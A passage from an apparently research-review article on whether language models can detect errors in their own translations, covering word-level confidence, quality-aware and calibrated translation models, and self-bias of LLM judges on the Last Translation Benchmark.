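| List of doubtful stretches | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

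Every method beat random labels, so both models had some information about where their errors were. But no method came close to giving an editor a reliable list of errors, and none was best for both models. Labelling each word worked best for Llama3-70B and worst for Aya23.

Asking the model worked about as well as reading its probabilities, which is useful to people who can't see the probabilities. In five of the ten combinations of model and language, verbalized methods significantly beat both internal measures, and the internal measures never significantly beat all the verbalized ones. The comparison somewhat favors verbalized confidence, because the best of five verbalized methods is more likely to come out ahead by chance than the best of two internal measures.

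The AUC figures are just as modest, with averages from 0.53 to about 0.62, where guesswork would give 0.5.

The methods also made different kinds of mistakes. When the models judged whole words, they flagged too many punctuation marks and too few nouns. All the methods had a higher average F1 on content words such as nouns and verbs than on grammatical words such as prepositions.

### Too much doubt about correct words

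Errors are so rare here that a model could match entropy's calibration error of 0.05 or 0.06 without distinguishing correct tokens from wrong ones. If 5% of tokens are wrong and someone flags 5% at random, then 5% of the flags are correct and 5% of the errors are found, so F1 is 0.05. The random scores in the table therefore imply that about 4% of Aya23's tokens and 6% of Llama3-70B's were wrong. A model that assigned 100% confidence to every token would have a calibration error of about 0.04 or 0.06, and an AUC of 0.5.

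When the methods were badly calibrated, they were underconfident. Marashian and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy for Llama3-70B on the tuning translations, and every method they plotted underestimated how often tokens were correct.

They show no such plot for Aya23, but arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If 96% of tokens are correct, a model that gives every token 100% confidence is only four points too confident. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most about 0.04 of Aya23's calibration error. The error was 0.48 when Aya23 gave a number for each token, so nearly all of it must have come from too little confidence in correct tokens.

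The model also doubted too many tokens when it listed the doubtful ones. The list allows only confidence values of 0 and 1, so its calibration error is the share of tokens labelled wrongly, which was nearly a third. Only about one token in twenty was wrong, so most of the mislabelled tokens must have been correct ones that the model had listed as doubtful.

This is the opposite of the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found on programming tasks, and of the inflated scores that models give whole texts in the Last Translation Benchmark. The experiment doesn't show why, but several explanations are plausible.

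A single wrong word can make a whole text fail. If each word in a 50-word passage has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the passage has only a 22% chance of being free of errors (0.97⁵⁰). If a model gives 90% confidence for every word and 90% for the passage, its confidence is too low for the words and far too high for the passage. Real errors tend to cluster, which would raise the 22%, but the model's confidence could still be wrong in both directions.

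The wording of the prompts probably encouraged doubt as well. The list prompt included the instruction "Scrutinize the translation for ANY deviation", and the prompts for the list and the numerical scores both included an instruction to mark understandable phrases that could be more precise or natural. By that standard, a model can find something to question in almost any sentence. These instructions can't explain the low token probabilities, which come from the original translation prompt, but competition between good wordings can.

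Some of the doubts may also have been justified. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional translators re-annotated part of the same competition's English–Russian data, including translations by Llama3-70B. The original annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked an average of 0.65 errors. The professionals spent 6.31 minutes and marked 4.66. The original marks covered only 21% of the errors that the professionals found, while the professionals' marks covered 90% of the original ones.

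The professionals used a different scheme, which included small flaws that a native speaker might overlook. But Popov and colleagues also had a third group use nearly the same procedure as the original annotators, and that group marked 3.34 errors per segment. So the original annotators probably missed many real errors, and a model would have been wrongly penalised for doubting the words that contained them. Comparing Llama3-70B's doubts with the professionals' marks would show how often this happened.

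### Verbalized and internal confidence barely agree

Although verbalized and internal confidence were about equally good at finding errors, they were only weakly correlated with each other. The highest average correlation was 0.17, between Llama3-70B's verbalized confidence for each word and its entropy (with the sign reversed, so that both measure certainty). For Aya23 the highest was 0.13, and its verbalized confidence for each token had a slightly negative correlation with both internal measures.

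A mock-archaic sentence in the data, "Plougheth mine feeldes", shows how the two can come apart. The Russian translation was *Мои поля орошаются*, which means that the fields are being irrigated, not ploughed. Here are the probabilities of its seven tokens, with the verbalized confidence after conversion to numbers:

| Part of the translation | Token probabilities | Verbalized confidence | Human verdict |
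|---|---|---|---|
| *Мои поля* ("my fields") | 0.086, 0.876, 0.797 | 1, 1, 1 | Correct |
| *орошаются* ("are being irrigated") | 0.174, 0.930, 0.914, 0.894 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Wrong |

The first token has the lowest probability, though it is correct. The first piece of the wrong word also has a low probability, but the remaining pieces have high ones because there are few ways to finish the word once the model has started it. The verbalized confidence is exactly right in this example, which Marashian and colleagues chose to show a disagreement, but verbalized answers were usually far less accurate.

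The correlation is also low outside translation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of confidence in 30 models. On eight classification tasks, the average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. The models chose from fixed options in those tasks, so probability was not split between equally good wordings. Competition between wordings therefore can't be the only reason the two kinds of confidence disagree.

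The two signals each carry a little information and barely overlap, so they may catch different errors. Combining them might work better than using either alone.

The verbalized numbers were also much coarser than the scale allowed. Both models gave only multiples of 0.1. For whole words, 97% of Aya23's answers and 49% of Llama3-70B's were multiples of 0.2. The prompt may have contributed, because it suggested about 0.2 or less for words that were doubtful and at least 0.8 for words that were certain.

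Newer models also tend to reuse a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on knowledge and mathematics questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 most often, and 79% of those answers were right. Yet the ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.88, well above the translation results. Rounding is therefore probably not the main reason the translation scores were so weak.

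Putting confidence into words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied phrases such as "I think" in 13 models, including GPT-5. It measured a model's internal confidence by how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Models used different phrases at similar levels of confidence, and the level behind any one phrase changed from task to task.

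### People also disagree about which words are wrong

Human annotators don't always mark the same words either, which makes an F1 of 0.17 look less poor. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used data in which six professional editors each corrected the same English-to-Italian translations, and another six did so for English to Dutch. When every edited word was counted as an error, each editor's choices matched those of the other five with an average F1 of 0.41. Even between each editor and their closest match, the average was only 0.47, and for the most distant match it was 0.34.

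One of the English sentences is about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps. The machine translated the phrase into Italian as making an extra jump. One editor changed the jump to a step, and another used the Italian idiom *fare i salti mortali*, literally "to do somersaults". A third rewrote the opening as well and changed "people" to "iPhone users". A model that marked only the word for "jump" as doubtful would be at least partly right by all three editors' versions, but its score would depend on whose edits it was compared with.

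The 0.41 is not an upper limit for the results of Marashian and colleagues, because these editors changed far more words than the competition's annotators had marked, and the random baseline was 0.27. But Sarti and colleagues found that the ranking of the best methods could change with the choice of editor. Marashian and colleagues used competition data with only one set of marks, so small differences between methods mean little.

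Sarti and colleagues also tested Aya23's internal measures on the competition data, adding one language pair, Czech to Ukrainian. Even with the cut-off that worked best on the test data, entropy reached an F1 of 0.16 and token probability 0.13, against 0.09 for their random baseline. Finding the wrong words was hard even for XCOMET-XXL, a metric trained on human error marks, which reached 0.24 when they used its error probabilities.

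Aya23 and Llama3-70B date from 2024, and the study covers only languages with plenty of written text, where errors are rare. It also can't show whether the words a model marks as doubtful reflect its own weaknesses or are just hard for any system. Researchers could test this by having each model score the other's translations with the same prompts. If Llama3-70B found Aya23's errors as well as Aya23 did, there would be no sign of self-knowledge.

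The task remains difficult for newer models. Almaghout and colleagues had four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, mark errors in translations from the 2025 competition. Measured by overlapping characters, the models' marks matched human marks with an F1 of 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.43 between two humans. At least 80% of the character positions the models gave didn't match the words they had quoted, so the researchers had to find the words by searching the text. On older data for two language pairs, the models did better, at 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.43 for humans, though they may have seen that data in training.

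## Translation systems trained to score their own output

Marashian and colleagues tested Aya23 and Llama3-70B without training them to find their own errors. Models trained for this can do much better. The training needs far more scored translations than human raters could supply, so researchers score them with an automatic metric. Some then teach the model to write a score after its translation, as if the score were one more word. Others train it to give better translations higher probabilities, then use the probability as the score.

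### Writing a score after the translation

Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, trained a conventional translation network with 551 million parameters which, like a general language model, writes one token at a time. They scored all 295.8 million English–German sentence pairs in the training data with MetricX-QE, an older relative of MetricX-25 that needs no reference translation. They then sorted the pairs by score into ten equal-sized bins, numbered 0 to 9, and added each pair's bin number to the end of the German sentence.

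After this training, the network translated a sentence and then output a bin number for the translation. Tomani and colleagues compared those numbers with MetricX-QE scores for the same translations. The median score rose steadily from the lowest predicted bin to the highest, and the network identified its bad translations well.

In a second version, the number followed the English sentence, so a user could request a level of quality. For "Needless to say, it was chaos", level 0 produced the German for "It was a very nice day". Level 5 left out "Needless to say", and level 9 gave a nearly perfect translation. This shows that the network had learned how the numbers related to quality, although this version didn't assess its translations.

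To use the predictions, the researchers had the first version produce 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest predicted bin. The probability of the bin number broke ties. They compared this with three alternatives, using COMET and the MQM error counts of expert annotators:

| Method | COMET (higher is better) | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one translation | 85.8 | 1.81 |
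| Best of 1,024 by the network's own prediction | 86.5 | 2.07 |
| Best of 1,024 by MetricX-QE | 86.9 | 1.50 |
| One translation, with level 9 requested | 87.1 | 1.43 |

COMET scored the network's own choices higher than ordinary translations, but the annotators found more errors in them. The increase is not marked as statistically significant. Good candidates were probably available, because MetricX-QE chose well from a similar list. The network probably chose badly because taking the top-scored candidate from a long list favours whichever one the scorer overrates most, even if the scorer can generally tell good translations from bad ones.

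The predictions were more useful as a first filter. A slower way to choose a translation is to compare every candidate with every other and keep the one most similar to the rest. With 50 unfiltered candidates, this method took 2,450 comparisons per sentence and reached a COMET score of 86.8. With only the five candidates that the network rated highest, it took 20 comparisons and reached 87.0, although the network still had to produce 1,024 translations first. Annotators rated only the 50-candidate versions, and filtering by the network's own predictions gave an MQM score of 1.45, slightly worse than the 1.41 without filtering.

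### Labelling a draft before revising it

A year later, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied the idea in *TASTE* to two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and BLOOMZ. They sorted translations that many systems had made for earlier WMT competitions by COMET score, and labelled the top 10% "Good", the bottom 50% "Bad" and the rest "Medium". They then trained the models on 30,000 examples of each label.

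A trained model first drafts a translation and labels its quality, then receives the draft and label in a new prompt and writes a revised translation. In one Chinese example, the draft was "Sweep the two-dimensional code to download the client". The model labelled it "Bad" and changed it to "Scan the QR code to download the client". In another example, the model wrongly labelled a draft about recyclable packaging for bagged water "Good", although the draft left out the water.

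For Chinese to English, the labels matched those derived from COMET with an F1 of 67.6 out of 100 for BLOOMZ and 69.8 for LLaMA-2. Random labels would score about 35. In another version, the models wrote a number from 0 to 100, which correlated with COMET at 0.77 for BLOOMZ and 0.80 for LLaMA-2. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, had a correlation of only −0.37 for BLOOMZ and zero for LLaMA-2. The models' match with COMET is more impressive because COMET used a human reference and the models didn't have one.

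The labels themselves did little to improve the final translations, however. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing LLaMA-2's labels before the second step. The model made more changes to drafts labelled "Bad", but its final translations had almost the same COMET score when every draft was given that label (79.51) as when the model's own labels were used (79.53). The score was 79.36 with random labels and 79.25 when every draft was labelled "Good".

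### Using probability as the score

Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, trained the probabilities directly. They worked mainly with Tower, a family of language models built for translation. For each of 2,009 English sentences, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 translations into each target language, and the metric COMETKiwi-XXL scored them. The model being trained then computed the log-likelihood of each translation, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole text. Training minimises

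loss = −(1/k) × Σ [(zᵢ − mean of z) ÷ s_z] × [(qᵢ − mean of q) ÷ s_q]

where k is the number of translations, zᵢ is the log-likelihood of translation i, qᵢ is its metric score, and s_z and s_q are the standard deviations. This is the Pearson correlation between probability and quality with a minus sign in front, so lowering the loss raises the correlation.

Suppose three translations have log-likelihoods of −20, −22 and −24 and metric scores of 60, 80 and 70. The model assigns the highest probability to the lowest-scoring translation, the correlation is −0.5 and the loss is 0.5. If training changes the log-likelihoods to −24, −20 and −22, the correlation rises to 1 and the loss falls to −1.

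The correlation would be just as high if all three translations became extremely improbable. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second loss term that trains the model to produce the highest-scoring translation.

The tests used data from the 2022 WMT competition with human MQM scores, for English to German and English to Russian. The model scored each translation by its average log-likelihood per token. For German, training Tower only on the best translations raised the rank correlation with human scores from about 0.515 to 0.54. Calibration raised it much further, and the calibrated 13-billion-parameter model did better than COMETKiwi, which had been trained on human ratings.

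The training scores came from COMETKiwi-XXL, which learned from human ratings, although Wu and colleagues emphasise that their method used none. COMETKiwi-XXL is a newer and larger relative of COMETKiwi, so the calibrated model beat a weaker version of the model that supplied its training scores.

The translations improved as well. Bilingual annotators gave 200 Chinese translations by a calibrated model an average of 5.49 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.77 for an existing Tower model. The calibrated model's translation was better in 106 cases and worse in 32.

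### The problem with a model's own translations

Two of the researchers then entered a calibrated version of Gemma 3 in WMT25 as both a translator and a scorer. *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task* (Wu and Monz, 2025) describes the same training, except that GPT-4o-mini translated the competition's source texts. The model therefore trained on the source texts it was later tested on, but not on their human scores.

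Wu and Monz report the serious weakness that the model scored its own translations significantly higher than those of other systems. They had not noticed this before because the 2022 test contained none of the model's own output. They don't give the size of the effect, but they expect the same problem in most metrics based on a model's probabilities.

The model translates by searching for the most probable translation it can find, and it also gives the highest scores to the most probable translations. Its own output will therefore almost inevitably score near the top, whether or not it is good. The score might still show which of two source sentences the model has translated better, but it isn't a fair way to compare the model's translation with someone else's.

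Part of the difficulty is that probability is split between several good wordings. Dinh and Niehues correct for this, without any training, by pooling the probabilities of the leading candidates. In the final version of their study, people checked the leading candidates at each step. They usually found only one right candidate when Whisper transcribed speech, but several when it translated. For Tower translating English into German, the correction raised the correlation with an automatic quality score from 0.158 to 0.414.

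The correction could in principle also reduce favouritism. If "like" and a comma are both leading candidates, a translation with either one gets the same score at that point, whichever the model would have produced. Dinh and Niehues did not test this.

### Agreement with the metric and agreement with people

A system that learns to predict a metric also learns the metric's mistakes, which can be large on difficult texts. In the WMT25 evaluation task, Lavie and colleagues found that chrF and two other simple comparisons with a reference outranked the trained metrics at scoring single segments, a result they could not fully explain. Specially designed tests also found metrics that scored fluent text too highly when it was unrelated to the source, showed gender bias, or agreed poorly with human ratings for languages with little written text.

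Checking a system with a second metric may not reveal such mistakes. Wu and colleagues trained Tower on each of three metrics in turn, and each time its translations improved on all three, but all three metrics belong to the COMET family. Tomani and colleagues point out that even MetricX-QE and COMET were trained on the same WMT data and may share biases.

Human ratings are therefore the better test, but the trained systems have only partly been tested against them. Tomani and colleagues had their network score other systems' English–German translations from 2023. Its scores had a correlation of 0.412 with human ratings of single segments, compared with 0.213 for its perplexity and 0.626 for its teacher, MetricX-QE. About a third of the teacher's agreement with human raters was therefore lost in training. Wu and colleagues also used human ratings of other systems' translations. Wang and colleagues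 compared their labels only with COMET.

None of these studies directly compared a trained system's scores for its own translations with human ratings of them. Tomani and colleagues came closest when they let the network choose among its own 1,024 candidates, and the annotators disagreed with its choices.

### Self-knowledge or a second skill

The training data gives little reason to call this self-knowledge. The scored examples came from existing sentence pairs, other competition systems or GPT-4o-mini. Wu and colleagues also trained on a model's own samples, but ran most of their analysis on the version that used GPT-4o-mini. A model trained on other systems' mistakes learns what bad translations look like in general, and can apply this to its own work as a separate metric could.

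The skill also transfers to other systems' translations. When LLaMA-2 labelled and revised German–English and English–German drafts by BLOOMZ, the final COMET scores were slightly higher than when it started from its own drafts.

Wu and colleagues argue that translating and judging are closely connected, and that a good translation system should inherently be able to recognise a good translation. In their German results, training on the best translations improved both abilities, but this didn't hold across languages. Increasing Tower's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters generally improved its translations but hardly changed how well its probabilities tracked quality. Tomani and colleagues also found that one ability could improve without the other. When they ignored the bin numbers, the network that had learned to predict them translated no better than the ordinary one.

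Dinh and Niehues found more support for a connection. They tested five sizes of Whisper, and with their correction, the models that translated better also estimated the quality of their translations better. Plain probability was a poor guide at every size, but for the weakest models the corrected estimates were even worse.

One of Dinh and Niehues's experiments comes close to a test of self-knowledge, because other models scored the same translations. People had marked each word in a set of machine translations as right or wrong. The researchers then scored the words with the corrected probabilities of the model that had written them, and with those of two other translation models, NLLB and Prism. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect match:

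| Scorer | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the translation | 0.146 | 0.232 |
| NLLB | 0.204 | 0.123 |
| Prism | 0.193 | 0.115 |
| Metric trained on human ratings | 0.220 | 0.257 |

Of the three translation models, the original model was the best at finding errors in its own Chinese translations and the worst at finding them in its German ones. Access to its own probabilities therefore gave it no consistent advantage. Differences in the models' ability in each language confound this comparison, because a model with better Chinese would find more errors in any Chinese translation. The trained metric, which had no access to the original model's probabilities, did best in both languages.

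## Scoring whole translations: the Last Translation Benchmark

Most LLM judges have had no special training in scoring their own work. They read a translation and score the whole text out of 100. Much of what researchers know about how models score their own translations this way comes from the Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) released in September. It contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, nearly all short texts, which people contributed because current systems translate them badly.

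### How contributors chose the examples

A contributor picks two languages, enters a text and writes a correct translation. Up to ten systems, including Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, then translate the same text. After reading their translations, the contributor writes one or more verification rules, each of which tests for one specific failure in translating the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks every translation against every rule and answers "pass" or "fail".

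The platform accepts an example only if the human translation passes all its rules and no more than two of the machine translations do. Contributors needed about ten attempts on average to find one that qualified. A second contributor fluent in the languages then checks that an expert translator could pass with the same information and that the machines' errors are serious enough to matter.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 systems, 19 of which the contributors had never seen, on 911 text examples selected mainly for difficulty and variety. A system's pass rate is the share of examples in which its translation passes every rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, about 41%, and most systems scored below 10%.

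### Two nurses with a world record

One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." "Nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but only men can hold a men's record. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, also means "sister" and refers to a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used its plural. The contributor wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers, and added a rule against *sestra* and similar words.

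Suppose a model that wrote *sestry* has to grade its own translation. The Czech is fluent, and the number of nurses, the distance and the record are correct. To find the mistake, the model must connect "men's" with a noun four words earlier, which it failed to do when translating. If it fails again, it will see no error and might give the translation 95 out of 100. A model that has the rule only needs to look for one word.

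Zouhar and colleagues' main argument for verification rules is that a judge may miss an error for the same reason that a translator makes it, and a precise description of the error gives the judge information that the translator lacked. However, a rule covers only one kind of failure, so a translation that avoided *sestra* but changed 100 metres to 200 would pass.

### High scores for translations that fail

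Six of the 29 systems also served as general judges. The prompt gave them the source and the translation, without any rules or reference, and asked for a single number on the same scale, from 0 to 100, that the study's human raters used. All six gave their own translations a higher average score than the human ones:

| Model | Its score for its own translations | Its score for the human translations | Other five judges' average score for the model | Human raters' score for the model | Own translations that pass, by its own check |
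|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 91.6 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 63.7 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 86.2 | 73.9 | 69.4 | – | 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 84.8 | 78.3 | 74.3 | 57.7 | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 80.7 | 74.4 | 77.6 | 61.1 | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3 | 90.8 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77.0 | 62.0 | 75.9 | 52.9 | 10.2% |

Qwen 3.7 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave its own translations an average score in the top band, which means that the text needs little or no proofreading. When it checked the same translations against the rules, it failed 87% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini gave itself a lower score than Qwen did, but still 15 points more than it gave the human translators. It was also generous when checking its own translations against the rules, passing 10.2% of them, while the other five models passed only 4.8% on average.

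A score and a pass rate measure different things, so the gap between 91.6 and 12.7% looks worse than it is. A translation with one wrong word fails under a rule, but might reasonably get 70 out of 100. Comparing the models' scores with those of human raters is fairer. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 people, fluent in both languages they worked with, score translations of 317 examples before seeing any rules. These raters gave Qwen 3.7 Plus 63.7, 28 points less than it gave itself. They gave the human translations 81.4, while the six judges gave them an average of 76.9, so the raters weren't simply stricter than the models.

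The raters' sample differs from the 911 texts that the models scored, so gaps of a few points mean little, but a gap of 28 points is probably too large to be explained by the difference in samples.

### Errors that models share

Favouritism towards their own work can explain only part of this, because the judges also overrated each other. The other five judges gave Qwen 3.7 Plus an average of 78.5, about 15 points more than the human raters did. So roughly half of the extra points it gave itself reflect an error that other models also make. For GPT-5.4 Mini, nearly all of them do, since it gave itself 24 points more than the human raters did and the other judges gave it 23 more.

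GPT-5.4 Mini scored 22 of the 28 other systems above the human translators. Qwen 3.7 Flash did so for 17, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemma 4 for 9 each, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite for 8. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the human translations above those of every other system, though not above its own.

Trained metrics that work without a reference did no better. COMETKiwi scored the human translations below those of all 29 systems, and the reference-free version of MetricX-24 scored them below those of 26. These metrics don't produce translations, so a preference for their own output can't explain the scores.

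Models also make the same mistakes on tasks other than translation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a stronger judge from another company may therefore help less than one would hope.

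Kim and colleagues also had models act as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and the model it is grading gets 60. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and on nine of those they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks as correct. The judge also rejects the model's correct answers to the five questions that only the judge gets wrong. The model's apparent score is therefore 60 + 9 − 5 = 64. In the experiments, judges consistently inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

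The Last Translation Benchmark accepts only examples that nearly all the systems on its platform get wrong, so it can't show how common shared failures are in ordinary text.

Using more judges doesn't solve the problem, because averaging them can't remove an error that they all share, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out. Checking for contradictions can expose some errors, since a model that accepts both a statement and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that this fails when the shared error is consistent. For example, if every judge accepts *sestry* each time, there is no contradiction to find.

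### Giving the translator the rules

Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether models could translate the examples correctly if they knew where the difficulty lay. They put the contributors' rules into the translation prompt. In another version, each model first wrote its own rules and then translated with those in view. The results are averages over several models:

| Information in the prompt | Translations that pass | General judges' score |
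|---|---|---|
| Source text only | 7.3% | 68.6 |
| Source text and rules the model wrote | 13.0% | 69.6 |
| Source text and the contributor's rules | 89.8% | 85.9 |

The models could usually translate acceptably once told what to avoid, but they rarely identified this on their own. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain from model-written rules to the extra reasoning involved in writing them. They add that when people submitted rules written by a language model, reviewers typically rejected them because the rules were too generic or missed the main difficulty.

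Many of the rules contain the answer, which makes the jump to 89.8% less impressive. One example is the rule for a Hausa sentence about rain falling *marka-marka*, which means in torrents. Google Translate produced "This monsoon is marked", and GPT-5.4 Mini translated the rain as falling "in patches". The judge's rule is to check for heavy or continuous rain, so a translator who sees it doesn't need to know the Hausa expression.

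Other failures have little to do with vocabulary. The Italian question *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* asks for the English word for *formaggio*, which is "cheese". Most systems translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which translates *formaggio* correctly but puts the answer in the question. Checking the translation against the purpose of the sentence could in principle reveal this mistake, but a second look at *marka-marka* won't help a model that has never learned the expression. The experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of failure, so it can't show how many of the errors a more careful judge could find without help.

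It is also only a loose test of whether models can predict their own mistakes, because the prompt asked for rules to check the quality of translations in general and didn't mention errors the model itself was likely to make.

The general judges picked up some of the difference. Their average score rose by 17 points when the translators had the contributors' rules, even though the judges never saw those rules. But they had given an average of 68.6, which means "good", to a set in which 93% of the translations failed.

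The judges may also prefer the way machines write. In the same table, they gave an average of 85.9 to machine translations written with the contributors' rules, but only 76.9 to the human translations, although nearly all of the human ones pass. A failure to notice errors can't easily explain this nine-point gap.

### Self-bias, and the odd case of Gemini 3.1 Pro

To measure favouritism separately from general leniency, Zouhar and colleagues calculated a self-bias score for each text:

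self-bias = (average rank from the other judges − rank the model gives itself) ÷ number of models

Rank 1 is the best. If a model ranks its translation fourth out of 20 and the other judges rank it tenth on average, its self-bias is (10 − 4) ÷ 20, or 30%. A positive score means the model favours its own translation. Zouhar and colleagues adapted the formula from *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which subtracts in the opposite order.

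| Model | Self-bias in general judging | Self-bias when checking rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 27.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.8% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.3% | −8.9% |

Five of the six models favoured themselves, and rules reduced this by two fifths to two thirds. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the rules give the judge more objective criteria. Some of the reduction may also come from ties, which leave less room for a model to rank itself above the others. Many translations tie because a rule check has only two outcomes and most translations fail.

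The models also rank quite differently by self-bias than by the scores they gave themselves. Qwen 3.7 Plus gave itself one of the highest averages but has the lowest positive self-bias, partly because it gives other models high scores too. For example, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol 89.7.

Generosity doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. Its self-bias is negative, meaning it ranked its own translations lower than the other judges did. Yet it gave them an average score of 95.3, the highest it gave any system, followed by 87.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five judges' averages placed Gemini between second and tenth. If the formula used these averages, Gemini's self-bias would be about +18%.

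The published score ranks the translations of each text separately, which could reverse the sign. For example, Gemini might give its own translation 95 and a rival's 100 on nine texts out of ten, then 95 and 20 on the tenth. Its own average would be 95 and the rival's 92, but it would have ranked its own translation second nine times. Ties could have a similar effect if many translations get the same high score, and Zouhar and colleagues don't explain how they ranked ties. Without the scores for each text, this is only a guess.

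Gemini 3.1 Pro's role on the platform may have affected its result for rule checking. An example could enter the benchmark only if Gemini failed most of the machine translations, so cases where it was too strict were more likely to get in. It passed 39.2% of its own translations, while the other five models passed an average of 41.5% of them. But contributors never saw general scores, so this selection effect can't directly explain the −8.3% in general judging.

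Gemini 3.1 Pro overrated its own translations despite its negative self-bias. It scored them 18 points higher than the human raters did. It also placed them 4.5 points above the human translations, while the raters placed them 4.4 points below.

### How far people agree with the rule checks

The human translations' 99.9% pass rate, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, is not evidence that they are good. The same person wrote each translation and its rules, and the platform rejected any example in which the translation failed. The human raters provide a more independent test. Even without the rules, they scored the human translations highest, but only narrowly, at 81.4 compared with 77.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

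Once the raters saw the rules, the gap widened, with human translations scoring 90.8 and machine translations 68.1. The raters may have missed some errors the first time, as the machines had. But the rules may also have led them to give more weight to whatever the contributor cared about, which could be why they raised their scores for the human translations too.

The rule checks also ranked systems much more like people did. The average Kendall's τ between the human ranking and the rule checkers' rankings was 0.905, compared with 0.349 for the general judges. These figures cover seven sets of translations, six by machines and one by humans, which make 21 pairs. All six rule checkers disagreed with the raters about the same single pair, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Among the general judges, τ ranged from −0.14 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculated from the published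 averages.

The human translations pass by construction, so including them makes the rule checkers look better. Without them, τ falls slightly to 0.87 for the rule checkers and rises to 0.60 for the general judges. The general judges could therefore distinguish better machine translators from worse ones to some extent, and much of their disagreement with people was about where to rank the human translators.

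Rules don't guarantee a correct verdict either. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini failed about one in ten of the human translations, while the other four checkers failed 1% or less. A judge may also rely more on what it learned in training than on the information in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this in question answering by replacing the correct reference answer with a wrong one. Judges were supposed to grade by the reference, but often didn't when it conflicted with their training, and several changes to the prompt didn't fix this. The benchmark's rules, unlike those references, are meant to be true, but the same kind of conflict would arise where what the judge learned is wrong, which is where a rule is most useful.

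Agreement between checkers also doesn't prove that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and another kind of judge apply written criteria to texts. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of the other kind. The cause could be shared training habits, unclear criteria or disagreement among the human raters, but the study could not separate these explanations.

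All of this evidence comes from deliberately difficult examples, on which general judges don't lower their scores enough when a translation fails. The benchmark doesn't show how often that happens in everyday use. Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of typical quality.

### Creative translations that judges mark as wrong

Literary translation offers a different test, because a good translator often departs from the literal wording on purpose. Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, used extracts of roughly 100 to 180 words from poems, short stories and thrillers. They had nine combinations of text and language, from English into Dutch and Catalan and from Russian into Dutch. Each had three versions: one by a professional literary translator, one by GPT-4o, and one that a professional had produced by editing GPT-4o's.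 Professional translators then marked the errors, and so did GPT-5.2. These are the totals:

| Version | Errors marked by professionals | Errors marked by GPT-5.2 | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 49 | 104 | 14 |
| Machine translation edited by a professional | 80 | 110 | 29 |
| Machine translation | 157 | 109 | 48 |

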